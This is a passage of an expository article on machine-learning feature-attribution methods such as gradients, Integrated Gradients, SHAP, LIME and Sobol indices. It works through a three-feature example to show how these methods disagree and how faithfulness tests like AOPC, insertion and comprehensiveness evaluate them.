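# Do Feature-Attribution Scores Reflect a Model's True Sensitivity to Its Inputs?

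## What is a feature-attribution score, and how is one computed?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each technique gives every input, or feature, a number called an attribution score, which people read as a measure of how much the feature matters to the output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Researchers have proposed dozens of these techniques in about a decade. The techniques often give different scores for the same prediction, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

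Formally, a model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x1, …, xn) and returns one number. Some models return more, such as an image classifier that gives a score for each of a thousand classes, so the user picks one output to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. A local attribution is a list of n scores, one per feature, for the model's output on a single input, such as one photograph or one loan application. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. The best-known methods are local, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that analysts also pool many local attributions to describe the model's global behaviour.

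People want different things from these scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the hypothetical example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has the flu. The scores show sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses them to decide whether to believe the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, imagine a lender who wants to know how much each fact about an applicant influenced the loan decision. In practice, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, it had become common for developers of medical-diagnosis models to train a model and then inspect its scores for artefacts, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

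Attribution scores have had their most concrete successes in helping developers find bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on unseen posts gave no sign of a problem, but the attribution scores for one post fell largely on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

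### The main methods

The simplest score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to the feature:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The partial derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and every other feature stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the absolute value of this derivative. They interpreted a large value to mean that a small change to the pixel would strongly affect the class score. A single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all the pixels, so the method requires very little computation.

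Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It extends the slope at x in a straight line all the way down. An example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how much the multiplication can matter. Suppose a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, and the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so x2 comes first. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so x1 comes first. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, and one asking where the predicted capital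 comes from needs the product. (Ancona and colleagues call the gradient "local" and the product "global", which is a different use of those words from the one above.)

Occlusion skips the calculus, removes the feature and runs the model again:

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Occlusion scores a feature by how much the model's output falls when that feature is removed and the rest are kept. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. Occlusion doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the model must be run again for every feature or patch.

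The value bᵢ is the feature's baseline, the reference value that stands for its absence. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the baseline takes its place. Common baselines are black for a pixel, a vector of zeros for a word, the average of the training data, or values drawn at random from that data. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used all zeros, because the background of those images is black. For DNA sequences they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

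Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, combines the gradient with a baseline. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline b to x, measures the gradient all along the way and averages it:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). The score is the feature's total change multiplied by the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along the path. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

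These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the output minus the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Along the straight line, the output depends only on α, and by the chain rule its rate of change at each point is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the partial derivative there. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. Completeness matters most when the output is a quantity that someone wants to break down into parts, such as an insurance premium. The gradient and occlusion do not have this property in general, and gradient times input has it only in special cases, such as a linear model with a zero baseline.

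Shapley values are complete too, but they come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint cost or payoff fairly among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

score of xᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The formula is easier to read as a procedure. Start with every feature absent, bring the features in one at a time in random order, and note how much the output rises when xᵢ arrives. The score is the average of that rise over all possible orders. Within any one order the rises add up to f(x) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the output with no feature present, so the averages do as well. The price is computation. There are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so for anything beyond a couple of dozen features the software usually samples or exploits the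 structure of the model.

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be "present". Sundararajan and Najmi favour replacing absent features with values from a fixed baseline, which they call Baseline Shapley. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. When S is empty, this is the model's average prediction, so an input's SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

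The choice can affect whether a feature gets a nonzero score, as well as how large the scores are. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that returns y² and ignores a second feature, x. In their data, x is nearly always 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in rare cases both equal 5. In those cases, the expected-output version gives x and y about 11.25 each, because x being 5 implies that y is 5. Baseline Shapley gives x a score of zero.

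LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, records the output for each copy, and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then looks for the simple model g, usually a linear one with few terms, that minimises

Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

over the copies z. The scores are the slopes of g, so each one is the typical difference a feature makes in the neighbourhood of the input. What counts as the neighbourhood depends on the weights, which the user sets. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights, with no penalty, makes the slopes equal to Shapley values.

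Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME therefore all work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods this way and classifies them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results.

### A three-feature example

A function small enough to check by hand shows how far these methods can part:

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3

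The output is min(1, 2) + 0.4 = 1.4 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used a two-input network identical to the first term to show where gradients fail and where removing one input at a time fails.

**Gradient.** At the input, x1 + x2 is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1. A slight change in x1 or x2 therefore leaves the first term at 1, so both derivatives are 0. The derivative for x3 is 0.4, so the scores are (0, 0, 0.4). Gradient times input gives the same scores because every feature equals 1.

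**Occlusion.** With x1 set to 0, the output is min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.4 = 1.4, the same as before, so x1 scores 0. By symmetry, x2 also scores 0. With x3 set to 0, the output falls to 1, so x3 scores 0.4. The scores are again (0, 0, 0.4).

**Integrated Gradients.** The path from baseline to input is (α, α, α), so x1 + x2 = 2α. The derivative with respect to x1 is 1 while α is below ½, because the sum is under the ceiling, and 0 once α passes ½. Its average over the path is ½. Multiplying that by the total change in x1, which is 1, gives x1 a score of 0.5, and x2 gets the same score. The derivative with respect to x3 is 0.4 throughout, so x3 scores 0.4. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) sum to 1.4, as completeness requires.

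The function has a kink at α = ½, so its derivative does not exist there, but a single point does not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that for networks with such kinks, the method's scores agree with those for smooth approximations of the same networks. A coarse sum does cause errors. With only five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, two lie below the kink, so x1 and x2 score 0.4 each and the total is 1.2. This total is 0.2 too low, a sign that the sum needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check.

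**Shapley values.** Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Rise from x1 | Rise from x2 | Rise from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first raises the first term from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders. The scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

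All the methods give x3 the same score, because its effect doesn't depend on the other features. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give the same scores on a linear model, so the disagreement over x1 and x2 must come from the cap on the first term. Either x1 or x2 alone is enough to bring that term to its maximum of 1. The gradient and occlusion start from the full input and change one feature, so the other feature keeps the term at 1, and x1 and x2 rank last. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also use inputs where the term is below its maximum. x1 and x2 affect the output there, so these methods rank them first.

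Ceilings like this are common in classifiers. The last step of many networks converts a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1, and once the probability is close to 1, further evidence barely changes it. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) recommend computing attributions for the raw score instead, which removes that ceiling but not the ones deeper in the network.

LIME can give either answer, depending on how it weights the altered copies of the input. If all eight on-off combinations of the three features count equally, the fitted slopes are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), although the fitted line then predicts 1.65 at the input, where the true output is 1.4. As the weights concentrate on copies with a single feature switched off, the slopes approach (0, 0, 0.4). The choice of baseline can also change the scores. If the baseline moves to (1, 0, 0), the first term is already at its maximum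 there, and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values return (0, 0, 0.4), which adds up to the new difference of 1.4 − 1.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also differ from each other. If x2 were 3 instead of 1, with the baseline back at zero, the path would reach the ceiling at α = ¼. Integrated Gradients would then give x1 a score of 0.25 and x2 a score of 0.75, in proportion to their values, while Shapley values would still give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and Najmi list proportional sharing among the properties a user might reasonably want. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan compared the two methods on the function min(x1, x2) and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

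The arithmetic in all of these lists is correct. Setting x1 alone to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both x1 and x2 to zero lowers it by 1, and a single number for x1 can't express both facts. A doctor or lender who saw only (0, 0, 0.4) would conclude that x1 is irrelevant, while one who saw only (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) would conclude that it matters more than x3. In what sense, if any, is either of them right?

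## What would make a score representative of a feature's effect?

Either of them can be right, depending on what they take the numbers to mean and which change to the input they have in mind.

A reader could take x3's score of 0.4 to describe the sign of its effect (raising x3 raises the output), its rank (x3 matters more than any feature with a lower score), the size of its effect (some particular change to x3 moves the output by 0.4) or its share (x3 accounts for 0.4 of the total of 1.4). Scores that give the correct sizes for a given change also give the correct signs and order, but scores can have the correct signs and order with the wrong sizes. Scores can also add up to the total even if none of them equals the effect of removing its feature.

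The change also needs stating. It could be a tiny nudge to one feature, or a stated finite change, such as an extra $5,000 of income. It could be the removal of a feature while the others stay, or its removal together with others. Or it could be the worst change within a budget, such as the three words whose deletion would lower the output most. In the three-feature example these come apart:

| Change to the input (1, 1, 1) | x1 | x2 | x3 |
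|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for a tiny nudge | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fall in output when the feature drops to half its value | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fall when the feature goes and the others stay | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fall when the feature goes after the other two have gone | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average fall over all orders of removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A lender who wants to know what happens if x1 alone goes to zero should use (0, 0, 0.4), which has the right sign, order and size for that change. The list (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) gets all three wrong. But if the lender wants to divide up the whole 1.4, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) does so, while (0, 0, 0.4) leaves 1.0 unaccounted for. Neither list gives the right sizes for a feature set to zero after all the others, though (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has the right order.

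The right ranking of features can also depend on the budget. With a budget of one removal, removing x3 does the most damage, lowering the output by 0.4. With a budget of two, the most damaging choice is x1 and x2, which lowers the output by 1, whereas removing x3 with either of the others still lowers it by only 0.4. The most damaging single feature is therefore not in the most damaging pair, so no ranking of the three features can be right for both budgets. The same thing happens with partial changes. Suppose an adversary may lower the features by a total of B, and no feature may go below zero. Lowering x3 alone does the most damage until B reaches 1.4, after which lowering only x1 and x2 does more.

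### Sensitivity and contribution

Part of the disagreement between methods is a difference in units. Sensitivity is the change in output per unit of input, and a contribution is an amount of output. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, illustrate the difference with the function

Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where Y = 0 + 1 = 1

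The partial derivatives there are cos(0) = 1 for X1 and −sin(0) = 0 for X2, so the output is sensitive to X1 and, for tiny changes, not to X2. But the sin term supplies 0 of the output and the cos term supplies all of it, so X2 makes the larger contribution. (Mamalakis and colleagues call a contribution an "attribution".)

The gradient measures sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes with a feature. Gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give contributions, which are amounts of output. LIME's slopes are contributions when the features are on-off switches and rates when they are raw values. The difference matters in practice because rescaling a feature changes its rate but not its contribution. If an analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the slope for income becomes a thousand times larger and may overtake the slope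 for age, although the model's predictions stay the same.

A feature's contribution can be defined only relative to a reference point, or baseline. At the input (0, 0), the terms of sin(X1) + cos(X2) give X1 a contribution of 0 and X2 a contribution of 1. The same function can be written as (sin(X1) + 1) + (cos(X2) − 1), which gives contributions of 1 and 0. Choosing a baseline removes this ambiguity. Relative to (0, π/2), where both original terms are zero, the contributions are 0 and 1. Relative to (0, 0), both are 0 because the input is the baseline.

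Mamalakis and colleagues found this dependence in a network that classified images of circles and squares. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to keep every prediction the same. The gradients didn't change either, but gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with its baseline still at zero, now scored the bodies of the shapes zero because those pixels had become zeros.

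### Qualitative and quantitative faithfulness

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, turned two of these readings into definitions for models with continuous inputs. The first concerns sign. Write sᵢ for the score of feature i at the input x. A method is locally qualitatively faithful if, around every input, there is some distance ε > 0 within which the following holds for every feature:

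- if sᵢ > 0, raising xᵢ alone raises the output and lowering it lowers the output;
- if sᵢ < 0, raising xᵢ alone lowers the output and lowering it raises the output.

The method is globally qualitatively faithful if this holds at any distance. Neither version restricts scores of zero, so a method that gave every feature a zero would satisfy both. A "strong" version also requires that when sᵢ = 0, changing xᵢ must not change the output.

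The second definition concerns size. A method is locally quantitatively faithful if, for a change h = (h1, …, hn) to the input,

f(x + h) = f(x) + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the change in the input, and e(h) is the error in predicting the new output from the scores. The error has to shrink faster than the change. If the error only had to shrink to zero with the change, any scores would qualify, because a small enough change in the input of a continuous model barely affects its output.

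Potyka and colleagues proved that the gradient is locally qualitatively faithful for any differentiable model, and that no other method with this property can give a feature a score whose sign is opposite to the gradient's. If the model is also monotonic, meaning that each feature pushes the output in only one direction, the gradient's signs remain correct at any distance from the input. The gradient is the only quantitatively faithful method, but the sizes of its scores remain correct at any distance only if the model is linear, since even a monotonic model can rise steeply in one place and slowly in another.

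For models that are not monotonic, no method can produce scores that represent a feature's effect more than locally. One example is a classifier with one feature, 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), which flags values far from zero in either direction, as a health model might flag both very low and very high blood pressure. At x = −0.5 the output is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, and raising x to 1 increases it to about 0.73, so neither a positive nor a negative score at −0.5 would give the right direction for both changes.

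How do the other methods fare? In the three-feature example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values fail even the local test of sign, because they give x1 a positive score at a point where raising x1 slightly does nothing. They can fail on a linear model as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model, with absent features replaced by typical values whatever the other features are, as

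score of xᵢ = βᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. Suppose the coefficient for body mass index is +2 and a patient is one unit below average. The score is −2, which is correct as a comparison with the average patient. But a patient who took the minus sign to mean that gaining weight would lower the predicted risk would have it backwards. Gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients have the same form on a linear model, with the baseline in place of the average. LIME behaves more like the gradient here: Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that its expected slopes on a linear model are proportional to the partial derivatives.

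Potyka and colleagues also trained logistic regression, a linear model passed through an S-shaped curve, on three medical and banknote datasets, and computed the rank correlation between the model's weights and each method's scores. The gradient scored 1.000 on all three, as it must. LIME scored between 0.976 and 1.000, and SHAP scored 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272. Under the formula from Chen and colleagues, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so a low correlation is roughly what one should expect. The experiment mostly shows that SHAP scores are not slopes, which is a useful warning because plenty of users read them that way. Potyka and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all seems too strong, and they allow that whether scores ought to represent the gradient is a philosophical question.

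### Plausible scores and stable scores

An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction. An accurate explanation can also look implausible, as with the newsgroup classifier's scores for "Posting" and "Host", which were useful because they looked absurd.

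Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. They could only tell by inspection that it matched the model if they already understood the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation matches the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted nouns and verbs and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on the model's output.

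For Jacovi and Goldberg, faithfulness concerns the model's reasoning process, not only its features' effects. Two networks could compute the same function by different internal steps. Each feature would then have the same effects in both, and scores that matched those effects would not show how the networks differ. Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, so researchers test for faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Running the model can answer the narrower question of whether a score matches the effect of a stated change. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead of calling an explanation faithful or not, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information, and anyone who looks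 hard enough will always find an input where it fails.

Stability is another related property, and papers name these properties inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that some papers use "sensitivity" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, while others call this robustness or stability. The "max sensitivity" in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) measures this property as the largest change in the scores over a set of slightly altered inputs, so lower is better. By contrast, the "non-sensitivity" metric in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) counts mismatches between the features with a zero score and the features that the model ignores.

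Stable scores need not be representative. A method that gave every feature a score of 1 for every input would be perfectly stable. Accurate scores can also change sharply between nearby inputs. In the three-feature example, the gradient is (1, 1, 0.4) at (0.49, 0.49, 1) and (0, 0, 0.4) at (0.51, 0.51, 1), because the model's behaviour changes between those points. Potyka and colleagues argue for requiring stable scores only where the model is stable, which seems right if the aim is to describe the model.

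### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of filling in absent features when computing Shapley values. They call the first "observational" and true to the data, because it uses the expected output given the features already present. They call the second "interventional" and true to the model. It ignores the features already present when filling in the absent ones, and it gives the formula above for linear models.

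Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, so its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was not, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the ignored feature. Observational scores can therefore misrepresent how a model responds to a change in a feature, even when the model ignores that feature entirely. But Chen and colleagues note that these scores can expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a feature its developers left out on purpose, such as race.

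Their other experiments show the same division. For applicants to a lending site, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, in the order the scores ranked them, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional order lowered the log odds much more. This is nearly true by definition, because in a linear model the interventional score, βᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly the change that comes from setting the feature to its average. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test cares about the disease rather than which genes the model kept, so it helped that the observational scores gave credit to genes the model had dropped.

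Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a source of controversy. The interventional version has its own drawback, since it can run the model on combinations of values that could never occur.

### Shares of variance over a population

Engineers and environmental scientists were using sensitivity analysis to study how outputs depend on inputs long before feature attribution existed. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the work on explaining machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and point out that machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's true importance. Local sensitivity analysis examines a single data point. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features at random and examines the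 output over the whole population, often by dividing up the output's variance.

The standard measures are the Sobol indices. For an output Y and independent features,

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total-effect index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all features except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed Xᵢ. The total-effect index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone fixed every other feature, so it includes the effects Xᵢ has only in combination with others. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends the total-effect index for finding features an analyst can safely hold constant, which are those whose index is close to zero.

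Suppose that in the three-feature example each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance of the output is then 0.2275. Fixing x1 removes 0.0625 of it on average, so S1 = 0.27, and x2 has the same index. Fixing x3 removes 0.04, so S3 = 0.18. These indices add up to 0.73, and the remaining 0.27 comes from the interaction between x1 and x2. The total indices are therefore about 0.55 each for x1 and x2, and 0.18 for x3.

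x1 has three times the total index of x3, yet changing x1 alone at (1, 1, 1) does nothing. The index averages over the half of the population where x2 is 0, in which x1 determines whether the first term is 0 or 1, and the half where x2 is 1, in which x1 has no effect. The figure of 0.55 is therefore of no use to an applicant in the second half. It also depends on who is in the population. If x2 were 1 for 99% of people, the total index of x1 would fall to about 0.06, even though the model had not changed. And because variance involves squares, no Sobol index can show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

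Even the simple interpretation of the first-order index holds only on average. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) notes that fixing a feature at one particular value can increase the variance. Here, fixing x1 at 0 raises it from 0.2275 to 0.29, because the output then depends fully on x2.

One can also compute Sobol indices for a single input. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) fades random regions of one photograph towards a baseline, by random amounts, and calculates each region's total index over the altered copies, so the population consists of versions of that photograph. The eight on-off combinations above are also the masked versions of (1, 1, 1), so on this reading the 0.55 applies to that input. It shows that x1 matters a good deal when other features are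 missing at random, but it would still mislead a user who plans to change only x1, because that change has no effect.

Some authors use "representativeness" for the number of cases an explanation covers, from one prediction to the whole model. Sobol indices over a population are highly representative in that sense, but they can poorly reflect a feature's effect on an individual applicant's prediction.

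## How is a score tested against the model's own responses?

After choosing how to interpret the scores and how to change the input, a tester runs the same model on the altered input and compares the change in output with what the scores imply. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, express eight published tests in one common form. The tests differ in which altered inputs they use, what counts as a good response to each, and how they combine the results.

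In the formulas below, x∖S is the input x with every feature in the set S replaced by its baseline value, so f(x) − f(x∖S) is how much the output falls when those features are replaced.

### One feature at a time

The simplest test removes each feature alone and correlates the falls with the scores:

correlation, over all features i, between sᵢ and f(x) − f(x∖{i})

An ordinary (Pearson) correlation compares relative sizes, while a rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order. In the three-feature example, the falls and the gradient's scores are both (0, 0, 0.4), so the correlation is 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), and the correlation is −1 because the only feature with an effect has the lowest score. Occlusion always gets a correlation of 1 because its scores are the falls. The test is therefore informative only about other methods, and only for a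 user who cares about single removals.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) shifts each feature by a fixed amount instead of removing it. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output, checking instead that the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. The main rule here is that if |sⱼ| > |sₖ|, shifting feature j should change the output more than shifting feature k by the same amount. The faithfulness score is the share of test inputs for which shifting the top-scored feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom-scored one. A second measure is the rank correlation, across all features, between |sᵢ| and the size of the change in prediction caused by shifting feature i. Another rule is that the ratio of the changes from the top two features should roughly match the ratio of their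 scores.

Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices from eight features and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines from eleven chemical measurements. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine.

| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that break the top-versus-bottom rule | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
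| Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Inputs that break the ratio rule | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores would break the top-versus-bottom rule about half the time, so 26% is a poor result for comparing the two ends of a ranking. The order of the features in between is even less reliable, and the sizes of the scores are less reliable than their order. Spieker and colleagues also shifted the features with scores near zero, and 26% to 33% of them changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance.

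Some of this shortfall comes from the test. Shifting every feature by the same amount measures sensitivity, but SHAP scores measure contributions, so even exact SHAP scores for a linear model could fail.

A related test by Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, masks random parts of an image thousands of times. It compares the regions that change the prediction when masked with those that change the explanation. Agreement between them is some evidence that the prediction and the explanation depend on the same parts of the image. But reversing the sign of every score would not change the result, so the test cannot show that scores match effects.

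### Removing features in order

Single removals miss whatever features do jointly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, remove features one after another, highest score first, without putting any back. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall over L removals:

AOPC = (1/L) · Σ [f(x) − f(x∖top k)], summed over k = 1, …, L

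A ranking that puts the influential features first makes the output drop early, which gives a high AOPC. The scores affect AOPC only through the order in which they rank the features. The original formula also counts step zero, where the output has not yet dropped, and divides by L + 1, which shrinks every value by the same factor for a given L.

Insertion runs the other way. It starts from the baseline, restores the features in order of score and averages the output, so a high value is again good. The three-feature example has six orders, but x1 and x2 are interchangeable, which leaves three cases:

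| Order | Falls as features go | AOPC | Outputs as features return | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0, 1, 1.4 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.133 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.733 | 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.067 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.6 | 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.267 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values produce the order in the first row, which has the highest AOPC possible here. The gradient and occlusion produce the order in the second row. Reversing that order, so that x3 goes last, would raise its AOPC from 0.733 to 0.8, so removing the features with zero scores first lowers the output more, on average over the test, than removing the feature with the positive score first. But the result depends on where the test stops. After one removal, the gradient's order has the higher AOPC, 0.4 compared with 0, but after two it has the lower, 0.4 compared with 0.5.

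The order in the third row comes last on AOPC and first on insertion. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, explain the difference through necessity and sufficiency. Their example is a model that outputs max(x1, x2) and ignores a third feature, x3, with all three features equal to 1. On zeros and ones, this function is x1 OR x2. Neither x1 nor x2 is necessary, because the output stays at 1 when only that feature is removed, but each is sufficient, because it produces an output of 1 alone. Removing features in the order x3, x2, x1 or x1, x3, x2 keeps the output at 1 until the last removal, so AOPC scores both orders equally, although the first ranks the ignored feature highest. Insertion scores them differently because restoring x3 first gives 0, while restoring x1 first gives 1.

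Samek and colleagues ran their test on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares of 9 × 9 pixels (15.7% of the image) with random values. The best rankings came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Rankings by the size of the gradient did badly, and on one collection their curve fell below that of a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient concerns small changes in a particular direction, while the test replaces whole squares.

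Many papers report the deletion curve, which plots the model's output as features are removed. Its average height over the same steps is f(x) minus the AOPC, so it ranks explanations identically, but lower values are better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses this version and stops after 15% of the pixels, because heavily damaged images may produce arbitrary outputs. The paper also points out that the curve follows only the class the model first predicted, while a removal may barely change that class's score but raise another class above it. Its "minimal subset" test therefore counts how many top-ranked features must be removed before the predicted class changes.

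Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look at one cut-off instead of a whole curve. DeYoung and colleagues defined them for *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. If R is the set of top-ranked words and f is the probability of the predicted class,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction depended on R. Low sufficiency is good, because R alone nearly restores it. In the three-feature example, with f as the raw output:

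| Scores | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Sufficiency, top 1 | Comprehensiveness, top 2 | Sufficiency, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

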